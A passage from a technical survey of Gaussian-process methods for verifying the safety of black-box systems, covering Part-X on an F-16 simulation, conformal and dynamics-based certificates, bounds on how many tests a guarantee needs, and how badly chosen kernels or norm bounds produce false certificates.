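2. It runs tests in each new box. Some are spread out evenly, and the rest go where the GP expects the greatest improvement on the lowest score so far.
3. It fits a GP to the tests in each box and calculates limits 1.96 standard deviations either side of the mean, at many random points.
4. If its estimate of the lowest lower limit in a box is above zero, it classifies the box as safe. If its estimate of the highest upper limit is below zero, it classifies the box as unsafe. Otherwise the box stays undecided.
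5. It shares out a further batch of tests among the classified boxes, with more for those where the GP gives failure a higher probability. If a box no longer meets the condition for its class, it becomes undecided again.

Part-X stops when it has used up its tests, when it has classified every box, or when every box still undecided is too small to cut. Step 5 is a safeguard that LSE lacks, since LSE never revises a classification.

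Part-X estimates the volume of the unsafe inputs in two ways. The cautious estimate is the total volume of the unsafe and undecided boxes. The second estimate uses the GPs to predict, input by input, where the score is below zero. Part-X can also apply its boxes and GPs to tests that another search has run, so testers can compare how well different searches covered the space. In the journal version, Pedrielli and colleagues suggest that testers keep adding tests until they are confident enough that no undiscovered failures remain.

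### Results on known functions and on an F-16

Pedrielli and colleagues first tried Part-X on three standard two-dimensional functions, shifted so that part of each is negative. They ran it 50 times on each function, with 5,000 tests per run, and compared the average results with 150,000 random tests. As shares of the input space, the results are:

| Function | Unsafe and undecided boxes | GP prediction | Random tests |
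|---|---|---|---|
| Rosenbrock | 47.5% | 40.7% | 40.7% |
| Goldstein-Price | 29.4% | 7.6% | 7.6% |
| Himmelblau | 32.0% | 17.7% | 17.0% |

The GP predictions are very accurate. Numerical integration of the formulas gives 40.7% for Rosenbrock and about 17.6% for Himmelblau. For Himmelblau, the GP prediction is closer to the integrated value than the random-test estimate, which is too low for chance to explain. The cautious estimate is much less precise, and for Goldstein-Price it is almost four times too high.

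Using a more cautious GP prediction made no difference, as the estimates at the 50%, 95% and 99% levels agree to every printed digit. Pedrielli and colleagues explain that Part-X had tested the unsafe regions so densely that the GP predictions there had almost no uncertainty. A tester who needs an upper limit on the unsafe share can therefore rely only on the cautious estimate.

Pedrielli and colleagues' second subject was a simulated F-16 with an automatic system for avoiding the ground. The inputs are the aircraft's initial roll, pitch and yaw, each within a narrow range, and the requirement is that it stays above the ground for 15 seconds. The score is the lowest altitude in feet. For each starting altitude, they ran Part-X 50 times and random testing 50 times, with 5,000 tests per run. They report volumes in cubic radians, which the table converts into shares of the input space.

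| Starting altitude | Runs that found a failure, Part-X | Runs that found a failure, random | Lowest score, Part-X | Unsafe share, Part-X | Unsafe share, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,300 ft | 50 | 50 | −38.5 | 5.3% | 5.3% |
| 2,338 ft | 35 | 15 | −0.45 | 0.038% | 0.018% |
| 2,338.2 ft | 23 | 6 | −0.25 | 0.032% | 0.006% |
| 2,338.4 ft | 4 | 0 | −0.04 | 0.026% | 0 |
| 2,338.5 ft | 0 | 0 | 0.06 | 0.024% | 0 |
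| 2,350 ft | 0 | 0 | 11.6 | 0.00003% | 0 |
| 2,400 ft | 0 | 0 | 61.7 | 0 | 0 |

When failures were rare, Part-X found them more often than random testing did. In these cases it also overestimated the unsafe share of the input space, which is safer than underestimating it.

In the rows without failures, the GP's assumptions are more useful when the margin is larger. At 2,338.5 ft, the lowest score found was less than an inch above zero, and the 95% range for the estimate from a single run extends to 0.068%. Without any smoothness assumption, 5,000 random tests with no failures would have put the share below 0.06%. At 2,350 ft, where the margin is 11.6 ft, the range extends to only 0.0004%, about 160 times lower than the random-testing bound. These ranges measure only how much the estimate varied between runs, so they would not reveal an error common to all the runs.

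### What the classification of a box rests on

Part-X assumes that the score is smooth within each region, but allows it to jump between regions. The regions are boxes with walls parallel to the axes, while a jump usually follows a slanted or curved surface. Some boxes will therefore contain part of the jump however often Part-X divides them. Dividing these boxes reduces their volume, but the GP's smoothness assumption still fails inside them.

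The theory also assumes that the tester knows the kernel's parameters, but Part-X estimates them from the tests in each box, and a box may contain only ten or so tests. If the estimated length-scale is too long, the limits are too narrow and Part-X may classify an unsafe box as safe.

Even with the right parameters, limits of 1.96 standard deviations apply to one input at a time. Classifying a whole box as safe requires a uniform band, which is wider. Part-X also checks its limits only at random points. It draws several batches of points, averages the lowest lower limit from each batch, and subtracts a small allowance for the variation between batches. This averaging can hide a low limit that appears in only one batch.

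Suppose that a box has three inputs and that the lower limit is 0.5 everywhere except in one corner, where it is −1. If the corner is a tenth of the box's width along each side, it fills a thousandth of the volume. With ten batches of 100 points, a setting from the experiments on test functions, Part-X has a 94% chance of classifying the box as safe. This can happen even when one or two batches contain a point from the corner, because the other batches outweigh them in the average. With the F-16 settings of 20 batches of 500 points, the chance is still about one in four. Using the lowest value over all the batches instead of the average would remove part of the problem without requiring more tests.

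Pedrielli and colleagues also prove bounds on the volume that Part-X misclassifies. For a box with n tests, the bounds use the quantity

δ = (ln(1/p) + ln(1/α) + 2 ln n + 1) / n,

where α is an error probability that the tester chooses and p is a probability that comes from the box's GP. The guarantee for a set of boxes is the product of 1 − δ over all of them. With 20 tests, α = 0.05 and the most favourable value, p = 1, δ is 0.50. For ten such boxes, the guarantee then holds with a probability of at least 0.001, which is useless. Reducing δ to 0.01 takes about 1,900 tests in a single box, and each run in the experiments had 5,000 tests in total.

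Most of the bounds for Part-X assume that the misclassified volume is already within the tolerance. A later theorem drops this assumption, but its proof uses the conditional bounds to calculate how probable the assumption is, so the argument appears to be circular. The evidence for Part-X is therefore mainly experimental. Its volume estimates have been accurate on functions with known answers, but it does not prove that the boxes it labels safe are safe.

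### Estimating confidence and failure rates from a GP

A tester whose search with another tool found no failing input may want to know how reassuring that result is. *Gaussian Process-Based Confidence Estimation for Hybrid System Falsification* (2021) describes a method that needs no new runs. It fits a GP to the inputs and scores from the search, finds the inputs where the GP predicts the lowest scores, and uses them to estimate the probability that no untried input fails. This probability depends entirely on the prior.

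*A Robustness-Based Confidence Measure for Hybrid System Falsification*, by Takisaka, Zhang and colleagues, bases its measure on coverage. The measure rises as the search covers more of the input space and explores low-scoring areas more thoroughly. It can help a tester compare two searches, but it is not a probability that the system is safe.

The tester can estimate the failure rate by averaging the GP's probability of failure over all inputs, weighted by how often each occurs in use. At an input w this probability is Φ(−m(w)/σ(w)), where m and σ are the posterior mean and standard deviation and Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. In *Maximizing Reliability with Bayesian Optimization*, Buckingham, Couckuyt and Branke (2026) use this average to choose product designs that rarely fail, such as memory chip cells, which may have to fail less than once in a million cases.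 They calculate that measuring a failure rate of 10⁻⁷ to within about 10% would take around a billion random tests.

The average includes the risk from regions the tester has not explored. In the earlier example with scores of 1 at inputs 0 and 2, the GP gives a 3.6% probability of failure at input 1 and almost 50% at input 5, which is far from both tests. A method that counted only inputs with a negative predicted score would treat both inputs as safe. If the expected failure rate is 0.01%, Markov's inequality implies that the true rate is below 0.2% with at least 95% probability, as long as the prior is right.

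*Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2023) estimates the failure rate of systems that return only pass or fail. The tester supplies an operational model, which is a probability distribution over the inputs in real use. A GP, passed through an S-shaped curve, predicts the probability of failure at each input. Each round runs three tests: one explores a likely input where the GP's prediction is uncertain, one refines the predicted boundary between passing and failing, and one samples the region where the GP predicts failure. The final estimate is the total operational probability of the inputs that the GP classifies as failures.

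Moss and colleagues applied this method to a neural network that finds the runway in camera images for an autonomous cargo aircraft. The two inputs were the angle of approach and the distance to the runway. The network failed 571 of 999 tests, and its estimated failure rate in use was 0.58%. The same number of random tests would have found about six failures, and an estimate from six failures can easily be wrong by 40%. At the time of publication, the method was supplementing the aircraft's certification with the US Federal Aviation Administration.

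On three toy problems with known failure rates, the estimates were within 1% of the truth after 999 tests. When the tests were instead chosen in advance or at random, estimates from the same GP were off by 17% to 58% on two of these problems.

The main danger for this method is an undiscovered failure region, because an unexplored area that the GP predicts will pass adds nothing to the estimate. Moss and colleagues tested each part of the method on a problem with two separate failure regions, using 90 tests. When all the tests refined boundaries, the search stayed around one region and the estimate was wrong by 94%. With all three kinds of test, the error fell to 3.6%. For a system that always gives the same result for the same input, the method returns a single estimate without a confidence limit. Moss and colleagues stress that the result depends heavily on the operational model, which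 they recommend learning from flight data.

### Claims about boxes without a smoothness assumption

*Statistical Verification of Autonomous Systems using Surrogate Models and Conformal Inference* (2020) also sorts regions into safe, unsafe and unknown, but its error probability does not depend on a prior. It uses conformal inference, which estimates the likely size of a model's next error from its errors on fresh tests.

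The tester fits any model to the scores in a box and then runs 19 new tests at random inputs. If the tester draws a twentieth input in the same way, the model's error there has a one in twenty chance of being the largest of the twenty. The prediction plus or minus the largest of the first 19 errors therefore contains the next score with a probability of at least 95%. If the model's lowest prediction in the box minus this error is still positive, the box counts as safe at the 95% level. A poor model makes the interval wider, but the 95% remains valid. The 2020 method uses a GP to decide where to split the boxes, so that it has fewer to examine.

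The guarantee applies to a random input, not to every input in the box. If 3% of the inputs in a box fail, there is a 56% chance that all 19 tests pass. Conformal inference therefore supports a claim about the share of unsafe inputs, even though the result looks like a map of verified regions. Pedrielli and colleagues point out another limitation, which is that the tester must fix the distribution of the tests in advance.

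### Modelling the system's dynamics instead of its score

In all the methods so far, a whole run of the system produces one score or one pass-or-fail result. In *Safety Verification of Unknown Dynamical Systems via Gaussian Process Regression*, Jackson, Laurenti and colleagues (2020) instead fit GPs to the dynamics, the rule that takes the system from its current state to the next. Each data point covers a single step and consists of a state, an action and a noisy measurement of the next state. They assume that each component of the rule has a bounded RKHS norm, which gives a uniform error band around the GP's predictions.

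The method then divides the safe states into cells and determines which cells the system can reach from each one. Suppose there is one state variable, and from a certain cell the GP predicts next states between 3.2 and 3.7, with an error of at most 0.1. As long as the error band holds, the next state must be in the cell from 3 to 4. If the predictions run from 3.8 to 4.1, the next state may be in that cell or the one above it. The method records this uncertainty as a range of transition probabilities. Standard model-checking software then calculates the lowest and highest probability that the system stays safe, over a fixed number of steps or indefinitely.

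Jackson, Laurenti and colleagues (2022), in *Formal verification of unknown dynamical systems via Gaussian process regression*, extend this to temporal logic specifications, such as reaching a target while avoiding certain regions. They again sort into three groups, this time of starting states. The system is guaranteed to meet the specification from states in the first group and guaranteed not to from states in the second, while the third group is undecided.

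Modelling the dynamics instead of the score avoids the corners that the scoring rule creates, because the scoring rule does not affect how the system moves from one step to the next. A tester can also check a new specification without running new tests, because the dynamics have not changed. Contacts and switching controllers still cause jumps in the dynamics, and the norm bound is as hard to justify for the dynamics as for the score.

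The tester also needs to measure the system's state, which is not always possible with a black box, and the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of state variables. The F-16 simulation has 16 state variables, so dividing each into ten intervals would produce 10¹⁶ cells, whereas Part-X searched only the three starting angles.

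## How many tests a guarantee costs

Methods that model the safety score need not divide the state space into cells, but the number of tests they need can grow just as fast with the number of inputs. Ghosh and colleagues' convergence result bounds the gap between the best score found and the true minimum by √(Cβₙ²γₙ/n) after n tests. The number of tests needed for a guarantee therefore depends on how fast γₙ, the maximum information gain, grows with n.

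### How fast the information gain grows

The table gives the growth rates for d inputs, leaving out constant factors. Hu and Simchi-Levi state the rate for the linear kernel. Janz, Akhavan and Tsybakov (2026), in *Maximum effective dimension and information gain*, proved that the other two are exact up to constants.

| Kernel | Growth of γₙ |
|---|---|
| Linear | d log n |
| Squared-exponential | (log n)^(d+1) / (log log n)^d |
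| Matérn | n^(d/(2ν+d)) |

The linear kernel is the extreme case of earlier tests making later ones predictable. Without noise, d suitable tests completely determine a linear function in d dimensions, and further tests only help average out any noise.

For the Matérn kernel with ν = 5/2, doubling the number of tests multiplies γₙ by 1.22 with two inputs, 1.46 with six, 1.74 with twenty and 1.93 with a hundred. A factor of 2 would mean that earlier results did not help predict later ones.

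### From information gain to a number of tests

With noise, the multiplier βₙ grows like √γₙ, so the gap shrinks roughly like γₙ/√n. For the squared-exponential kernel, the search needs about (1/ε²)(log(1/ε))^(2d) tests to get within ε of the minimum, ignoring further logarithmic factors. For the Matérn kernel, γₙ/√n shrinks only if d is less than 2ν, so with ν = 5/2 the convergence guarantee covers at most four input dimensions. With six, the bound on the gap grows as the tester runs more tests, so it can't guarantee that the search will end.

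The limit used to be stricter. When Scarlett, Bogunovic and Cevher (2017) compared the bounds then available in *Lower Bounds on Regret for Noisy Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization*, d(d + 1) had to be less than 2ν, which allows only one input variable at ν = 5/2. They suspected that this restriction came from the proofs rather than from the problem itself.

A tester can avoid the restriction by always testing the input with the largest posterior standard deviation, which allows the narrower bands for non-adaptive tests. The information gain limits the sum of the squared standard deviations at the tested inputs. Each test is at the most uncertain input, and the largest uncertainty never increases, so after n tests every posterior variance in W is at most about γₙ/n. The band is then narrower than ε everywhere once n/γₙ reaches about 1/ε², again ignoring logarithms. For the Matérn kernel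 this gives

n ≈ (1/ε)^(2 + d/ν),

which is finite for any number of inputs.

The tester can verify the system once the band is narrower than the system's safety margin, which is its lowest score anywhere in W. A system that passes comfortably therefore needs far fewer tests than one that barely passes. With ν = 5/2, halving the margin multiplies the number of tests by about 7 with two inputs, 21 with six and 1,000 with twenty. Making the margin ten times smaller multiplies the number by about 630 with two inputs and 25,000 with six.

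### Hiding a dip between the tests

These counts are for particular methods, and a cleverer method might need fewer tests. To find how many tests every method needs, suppose that a system scores exactly ε in every test, without noise. The tester uses ε as the prior mean, and the difference between the score and ε has RKHS norm at most B. The tester has to rule out a score of zero somewhere between the tested inputs.

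Under a Matérn kernel, a smooth dip of depth ε and small radius r has a norm of about ε/r^ν. The norm depends on derivatives up to order s = ν + d/2, and those of the highest order are about ε/r^s. Squaring this and integrating over the dip's volume, proportional to r^d, gives about ε²/r^(2ν), whose square root is ε/r^ν.

The narrowest dip that the norm bound allows therefore has a radius of about (ε/B)^(1/ν). If every input ranges from 0 to 1, about

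(B/ε)^(d/ν)

such dips fit side by side without overlapping. Each is a possible failure that affects no test outside it, so the tester has to visit every one. Choosing tests adaptively doesn't help, because every test returns ε until one lands in the dip. Choosing them at random doesn't help much either. A tester who has visited half of the places misses a randomly placed dip half the time.

With B/ε = 10 and ν = 5/2, about 2.5 dips fit along each side of the input space. The table gives the resulting number of tests, ignoring constants.

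| Inputs | ν = 1/2 | ν = 3/2 | ν = 5/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10⁴ | 22 | 6 |
| 6 | 10¹² | 10⁴ | 250 |
| 20 | 10⁴⁰ | 2 × 10¹³ | 10⁸ |
| 100 | 10²⁰⁰ | 5 × 10⁶⁶ | 10⁴⁰ |

This many tests is also enough, up to a constant factor. Janz and colleagues show that noise-free tests on a grid with M intervals per side leave an error of at most about B/M^ν under a Matérn kernel. Getting the error below ε takes M ≈ (B/ε)^(1/ν), which means about (B/ε)^(d/ν) tests in total. So in the worst case, a plain grid is about as good as any adaptive search.

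### How far to trust the large numbers

The missing constants depend on d. Scarlett and colleagues, whose proof uses similar dips, treat d as fixed and assume that ε/B is small. The rows for 20 and 100 inputs therefore show how the number of tests scales, but they are not proven minimums. With ε/B at 0.1 and so many inputs, the dips may be too wide for the argument to apply.

For the squared-exponential kernel, a lower bound on the number of tests can be calculated directly, again with B/ε = 10 and noise-free tests. Each input variable runs from 0 to 1, and the length-scale is 1. A certificate requires a posterior standard deviation below 0.1 everywhere, so the tests have to remove more than 99% of the prior variance. The variance splits into independent patterns, and averaged over the input space, n tests can remove at most the variance held by the n largest. With one input variable, a nearly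 constant pattern holds about 93% of the variance and a roughly linear one holds most of the rest. With more variables, the patterns are products of these, and the variance is spread over many more of them. Removing 99% takes at least 3 tests with two variables, more than 20 with six, more than 10,000 with twenty and more than 10¹⁵ with a hundred.

Even with the smoothest common kernel, a hundred inputs therefore require too many tests at this length-scale. But with a length-scale of 10, the same calculation gives a minimum of only about 90 tests for a hundred inputs, because the score is nearly linear across the whole range. The number of tests depends less on the number of inputs than on how much the score can curve along each one.

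### What noise multiplies

With noise, testing each possible dip once is not enough. Cai and Scarlett (2020), in *On Lower Bounds for Standard and Robust Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization*, give a simple proof for the Matérn kernel, using dips that Bull introduced in 2011 for noise-free optimization. Their theorem is about finding an input whose score is close to the best, but the argument also applies to verification.

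Suppose the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation R. The tester wants to verify the safe system with probability at least 1 − δ, and to verify a system with a dip with probability at most δ. The two systems differ only inside the dip, and by at most ε, so a run there provides at most ε²/2R² units of evidence. The tester therefore needs an average of at least

(2R²/ε²) ln(1/(2.4δ))

runs in every place where a dip could be. At δ = 0.05, this is 4.2 runs if the noise is as large as the margin and 420 if it is ten times as large. With six inputs and ν = 5/2, the 250 noise-free tests become about 1,100 or 106,000. The bound also holds on average for a tester who decides along the way when to stop.

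Lowering the error probability takes comparatively few extra tests. Going from 5% to one in a million multiplies the bound by about six. The total grows as (1/ε)^(2 + d/ν). The rule that tests the most uncertain input has the same exponent, so no method can improve on that exponent in the worst case.

For the squared-exponential kernel, Scarlett and colleagues proved that the number of tests must grow at least as fast as (R²/ε²)(log(B/ε))^(d/2). A dip that is exactly zero outside a small region has infinite norm under this kernel, so they used ripples that fade quickly with distance. The power of the logarithm still increases with d, but shrinking the margin ε adds far fewer tests than it does with a Matérn kernel.

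*A General Ω̃(√(Tγ_T)) Lower Bound for Kernel Bandits* (Ma and Scarlett, October 2026) extends lower bounds on cumulative regret to every non-constant continuous kernel on a closed and bounded set of inputs. Cumulative regret is the sum over T tests of the gap between each score and the best possible one. In the worst case it is at least of order √(Tγ_T/log T), and the best algorithms come within logarithmic factors of this. The theorem doesn't directly give the number of tests a certificate needs, because a tester who wants one has no reason to keep every score close to the best. It is still good evidence that the information gain γ_T measures the difficulty of these problems for kernels in general.

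### Lipschitz certificates and the value of smoothness

If f has Lipschitz constant L, a noise-free test at w with score f(w) rules out failures in a ball of radius f(w)/L around w, as in the sine-cosine example. The tester has verified the system once these balls cover W. If the tester stops earlier, they can still use L to bound how far the true minimum lies below the best score found.

A test with a higher score rules out failures in a larger ball around it, so the number of tests needed is roughly the integral of (L/f(w))^d over W. Suppose there are two inputs, each ranging from 0 to 1, and L = 1. If the score is 0.1 everywhere, the integral is 100. If the score is 1 on 99% of the space and 0.1 on the rest, the integral is only about 2. An adaptive search can use fewer tests where the score is high, while a uniform grid fine enough for the worst region puts most of its tests there. With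 six inputs, the low-scoring 1% of the space would need about 10,000 tests and the other 99% about one.

In the worst case, where the score is close to ε everywhere, a guarantee takes about (L/ε)^d tests. With L/ε = 10, this is 100 tests for two inputs and a million for six, compared with about 6 and 250 for the Matérn kernel with ν = 5/2 and B/ε = 10. The extra smoothness reduces the exponent from d to d/ν because a narrow dip has to bend sharply, and the norm penalizes bending as well as slope. *Consequences of Kernel Regularity for Bandit Optimization* (Lee and Javidi, 2025) likewise finds that algorithms perform better on smoother functions and can perform very badly on functions with many inputs and little smoothness.

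The comparison overstates the smooth kernel's advantage, because a function's norm can be much larger than its Lipschitz constant. Ignoring constants, if L/ε is 10, the kernel with ν = 5/2 requires fewer tests only when B/ε is below about 316. A tester with ten times as many input variables also has to assume roughly ten times as many derivatives to hold d/ν constant.

### Why finding a failure can be much cheaper

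If a single narrow dip is equally likely to be in any of M places, a search finds it after about M/2 noise-free tests on average, while certifying that there is no dip takes M. Searching takes far fewer tests than certifying when failures are easier to find than this.

Failures can be easier to find when they cover much of the input space or when the score slopes down towards them over a long distance. If 1% of the input space fails, random testing finds a failure after 100 tests on average, regardless of the number of input dimensions. If there is a slope, a tester can estimate it from d + 1 nearby tests, where d is the number of input dimensions, so each step downhill takes 21 tests in twenty dimensions. Neither shortcut is enough to certify a safe system, because a certificate must also cover regions that no downhill path reaches.

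Noise widens the difference between finding a failure and certifying that there is none. If the true average at a suspect input is −η, a tester can confirm the failure by repeating the test there a number of times proportional to R²/η². A certificate requires repeated runs in every region that could contain a dip below zero. A tester looking for a failure also doesn't have to work out which failure is worst, as an optimizer would.

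Severe failures also take fewer tests to rule out. In the example with B = 1 and a usual score of 0.1, a dip to −0.4 has a depth of 0.5 instead of 0.1, so B divided by the depth is 2 instead of 10. With ν = 5/2 and ignoring constants, ruling out failures that severe takes about 5 tests with six inputs and 256 with twenty, compared with 250 and 10⁸ for ruling out all failures. A tester who cannot run enough tests to rule out all failures may still be able to run enough to guarantee a limit on how severe a failure can be.

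### Reducing the number of inputs

When a system has many inputs, a tester can assume that the score depends on only a few combinations of them. Ghosh and colleagues mention random embeddings, in which the tester searches only inputs of the form w = Az, where A is a random matrix and z is a vector of a few new variables. If the score of a system with a hundred inputs depends on only six combinations of them, a six-dimensional z is almost always enough to reach every possible score, provided that the inputs this requires are within the allowed limits. The bound for ν = 5/2 then falls from 10⁴⁰ tests to 250.

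The certificate covers only the inputs that the embedding can reach, which are a tiny part of W. It extends to the rest only if the assumption about the six combinations is true. If the other directions can change the score by at most η, the tester can require a lower limit above η instead of zero, but must know η. In the 100-input car experiment, where the assumption had no particular justification, compressing the inputs led the search to find fewer collisions. If the neglected inputs vary during the tests, fitting the GP can also magnify the error they cause. *Sharper Guarantees for Misspecified Kernelized Bandit Optimization* (Maran and Szepesvári, 2026) reduces this problem for some kernels.

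Additive kernels keep all the inputs but restrict how they interact. The tester assumes the score is a sum of functions that each depend on a small group of inputs, and builds the kernel by adding one kernel per group. The information gain is at most the sum of the groups' gains. With twenty inputs in ten separate pairs and ν = 5/2, the gain grows as n^0.29 instead of n^0.8.

Without noise, the tester can examine one pair at a time while holding the other inputs at reference values. Suppose each pair's function has a norm of at most B, and B/ε = 10. To keep the total error within ε, the tester must learn each function to within ε/10, which takes about 40 tests per pair. The whole system then needs about 400 tests instead of 10⁸.

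The assumption rules out failures that require a combination of inputs from different groups. Safety failures often do, as when strong wind coincides with a heavy payload and a low battery. For example, if the score is 1 − 2abc, with inputs a, b and c each between 0 and 1, a tester who varies two inputs at a time and holds the third at zero gets exactly 1 in every test. An additive model fitted to these results predicts 1 everywhere, but the score at a = b = c = 0.8 is −0.024.

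Allowing more interactions between inputs requires more tests. With twenty inputs there are 190 possible pairs and 1,140 possible triples. Under the same assumptions, with the permitted error shared equally, allowing every pair raises the number of tests from 400 to about 80,000. Allowing every triple raises it to about 84 million, nearly as many as the 100 million required with no additive assumption.

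## What goes wrong when the system is rougher than assumed

In a version of the two-test example, a tester certifies a system that fails. The system scores 1 at inputs 0 and 2, without noise, and the tester uses a squared-exponential kernel with a length-scale of 1. With a norm bound of B = 1.5, the lower limit is positive throughout the range W from 0 to 2, with a minimum of 0.18 at input 1, so the tester stops and declares the system verified.

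Suppose that the true score, with rounded coefficients, is

f(w) = 2.503e^(−w²/2) + 2.503e^(−(w − 2)²/2) − 3.036e^(−(w − 1)²/2).

This function scores 1 at inputs 0 and 2, as observed, but 0 at input 1, which counts as a failure. Its squared norm is the sum of each bump's coefficient times the score at that bump's centre: 2.503 × 1 + 2.503 × 1 − 3.036 × 0 = 5.006, so its norm is 2.24. A function with a norm of 2.5 that fits the same two tests can go as low as −0.19 at input 1.

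The two scores do not contradict the assumption that B = 1.5, because some function with a norm of 1.33 also fits them. A third test at input 1 would expose the mistake, but setting B too low makes the band so narrow that the tester has no reason to run that test and ends the search. With B = 2.24, the lower limit at input 1 would have been −0.26, and the tester would have tested there next.

### What the stated error probability covers

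Without noise, the bound is supposed to hold with certainty, so the tester has no error probability to report. With noise, the tester chooses an error probability δ, but it doesn't cover this mistake. Suppose B = 1.5 and δ = 0.05, and the tester repeats the tests at 0 and 2 many times, with λ chosen to suit the planned number of runs. With enough runs, the averages settle at 1, Abbasi-Yadkori's lower limit at input 1 rises above zero, and the tester almost certainly issues a false certificate, although its stated error probability is 5%. If δ is one in a million, the same thing happens after more runs.

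The theorem behind the band guarantees a failure probability of at most δ only if the norm is at most B. If the norm is larger, the theorem sets no limit on how often the band fails.

Under the random-draw assumption, the error probability counts functions like this one but weights them by the prior. The probability that input 1 fails is 3.6% with a length-scale of 1 and about 1.5 in ten billion with a length-scale of 2. But the two scores are only 1.6 times as probable under the longer length-scale, so a tester who considered both length-scales equally likely before seeing the scores should put the probability of failure at about 1.4%.

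### Norm bounds that are too low

The scores give the tester only a lower bound on the norm. Bull (2011), in *Convergence rates of efficient global optimization algorithms*, proves that the smallest norm compatible with noise-free scores never falls as tests accumulate and never exceeds the true norm. In the example, this lower bound is 1.33 after two tests and would rise to 2.24 after the third. Bull adds that any estimate of the norm must sometimes be poor, because the function may have a spike that no test has hit.

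Fiedler and colleagues also know of no way, except in trivial cases, to turn realistic engineering knowledge about a system into a numerical upper bound on the RKHS norm. Some of the known formulas they review give lower bounds, and others help explain what the norm penalizes. Researchers still assume that the number is available. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025) takes the norm as known, and *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) assumes a known bound on it.

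### Length-scales that are too long

A norm bound is meaningful only for a given length-scale. The table shows how the two-test example changes with the length-scale. The last column gives the smallest norm of any function that scores 1 at inputs 0 and 2 and scores 0 at input 1. A tester whose bound B is below this number can rule out a failure at input 1.

| Length-scale | Probability of the two scores, relative to length-scale 1 | Standard deviation at input 1 | Smallest norm that allows a failure at input 1 |
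|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.593 | 2.24 |
| 2 | 1.6 | 0.175 | 6.39 |
| 4 | 3.0 | 0.044 | 23.3 |
| 10 | 7.3 | 0.007 | 142 |

With B = 5, a tester who assumes a length-scale of 1 would keep testing, but one who assumes a length-scale of 2 would certify the system even though it fails. No value of B is correct at the longer length-scale, because the true score consists of three bumps of width 1, and by Minh's formula such a bump has infinite norm under a squared-exponential kernel whose length-scale is √2 or more.

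A length-scale that is too short is less dangerous. Bull shows that the function still belongs to the space, and that halving the length-scale of one input raises the norm by at most a factor of √2. With ten inputs, halving every length-scale can raise the norm by a factor of 32. The tester then has to raise B to match, and needs more tests.

A long length-scale also affects where the search goes. *Diagnosing and fixing common problems in Bayesian optimization for molecule design* (2024) gives a one-dimensional example in which measurements on the left make the right-hand side seem not worth exploring under an over-smoothed model. The tester then skips the tests that could reveal the error.

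### Fitting the kernel to a few tests

Testers seldom know the length-scale, so most estimate it by maximum likelihood, choosing the value that makes the observed scores most probable. In the table, that probability rises without limit as the length-scale grows, so for two equal noise-free scores, maximum likelihood selects the longest length-scale the software allows. The uncertainty between the tests then almost disappears, although nobody has tested anything there.

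More tests give a better-defined estimate of the length-scale, but with few data the probability often declines slowly on either side of its maximum, as Capone, Lederer and Hirche (2022) explain in *Gaussian Process Uniform Error Bounds with Unknown Hyperparameters for Safety-Critical Applications*. Much shorter length-scales then fit the scores almost as well, and the fitted model does not account for them.

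Capone and colleagues tested fitted GPs on standard data sets by counting how many held-out values fell outside a band whose width was a fixed multiple of the GP's standard deviation. With their formula as printed, a correct model would miss about 16% of values. The GP fitted to 50 points from a data set of Boston house prices missed 41%. With 850 points from a robot arm with 21 inputs, the GP missed 98%, and with 10,000 points it still missed 97%. On a data set of wine quality it missed only 4%. Some of the misses may be due to measurement noise, which affects the held-out values but isn't included in the printed band. However, when Capone and colleagues kept the same multiplier but used a standard deviation that allowed for other plausible kernel parameters, the robot-arm figure fell from 98% to 8%, so most of those misses came from the fitted parameters.

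Fitting the prior variance can also make the band too narrow. If the true score has norm ‖f‖ and the tests are noise-free, the band may have to extend as far as ‖f‖σₙ(w) either side of the mean to contain the score, where σₙ(w) is the posterior standard deviation under a prior with variance 1. After n tests, the maximum-likelihood estimate of the prior variance is at most ‖f‖²/n, so a band of two fitted standard deviations extends at most 2‖f‖σₙ(w)/√n either side. After 100 tests, that is at most a fifth of the width the worst case requires.

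Bull proves that a search using expected improvement can fail completely when the kernel has finite smoothness and its parameters are fitted to the data. For any probability below 1, there is a function of small norm on which the search is at least that likely never to get close to the minimum, however many tests it runs. Bull's example is a well-behaved function with flat stretches. Such functions are reasonable to optimize, but a draw from the prior has probability zero of being one.

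The fitted values also may not reveal that the model is wrong. *Maximum likelihood estimation and uncertainty quantification for Gaussian process approximation* (2020) mentions some evidence that the fitted length-scale can settle at a constant even when the model is misspecified, so a stable estimate doesn't prove that the kernel is right.

### Corners and jumps

A score with a jump has infinite norm under every continuous kernel, so every B is too low. How badly this misleads the tester depends on the kernel. Suppose a wheel scores −1 between inputs 0.2 and 0.3, where it drops into a pothole, and the tester has tried only inputs 0 and 0.5, where it passes safely and scores 1. With a length-scale of 1 and B = 10, the squared-exponential kernel gives a lower limit of 0.59 at input 0.25, so the tester would certify the failing stretch. The Matérn kernel with ν = 1/2 gives −4.0 there, so the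 tester would keep testing. B is too low for both kernels, but the Matérn kernel allows sharper drops between tested inputs.

For a fixed kernel and noise level, a failing score shifts the posterior mean but does not widen the uncertainty band. A tester who finds one narrow region of failure therefore gets a band no wider at other inputs than if all the same runs had passed.

Corners are milder, but when Ghosh and colleagues fitted a single GP to the sine-cosine function, its corners still pushed it outside the 95% band. However, when Fiedler and colleagues used a squared-exponential kernel on functions from the space of the Matérn kernel with ν = 3/2, their optimizers performed about as well as with the correct kernel. They kept the correct length-scale, which they suspect matters more than the type of kernel. Those functions had one input and no corners, so the result is weak evidence about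 systems with thresholds or contacts.

### Systems that are rough only in places

A drone may respond smoothly to light wind and erratically near its thrust limit. The usual kernels have one length-scale for the whole input space, so the many uneventful tests in light wind also affect how smooth the fitted model is in strong wind.

Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause (2019), in *No-Regret Bayesian Optimization with Unknown Hyperparameters*, illustrate this with a function that is almost a straight line except for one bump, which contains the optimum. Their prior favoured short length-scales, but after a few tests outside the bump, most of the probability had moved to length-scales much longer than the true one. They averaged over all plausible length-scales instead of picking the best, but the band of two standard deviations still missed the bump, and the search got stuck at a lower peak.

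The function belonged to the kernel's RKHS, so a confidence band with the correct length-scale and norm bound would have been valid. Berkenkamp and colleagues blame the GP model rather than the fitting method. They argue that under a GP with a single length-scale, a function that is smooth in one place and bumpy in another is very improbable. They accept that maximum likelihood is often good enough when the function resembles a draw from the prior.

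A tester who sets the parameters by hand can allow for the bump, but only by using the length-scale of the roughest part everywhere. That requires many tests in the smooth parts as well.

### How often the bands failed in experiments

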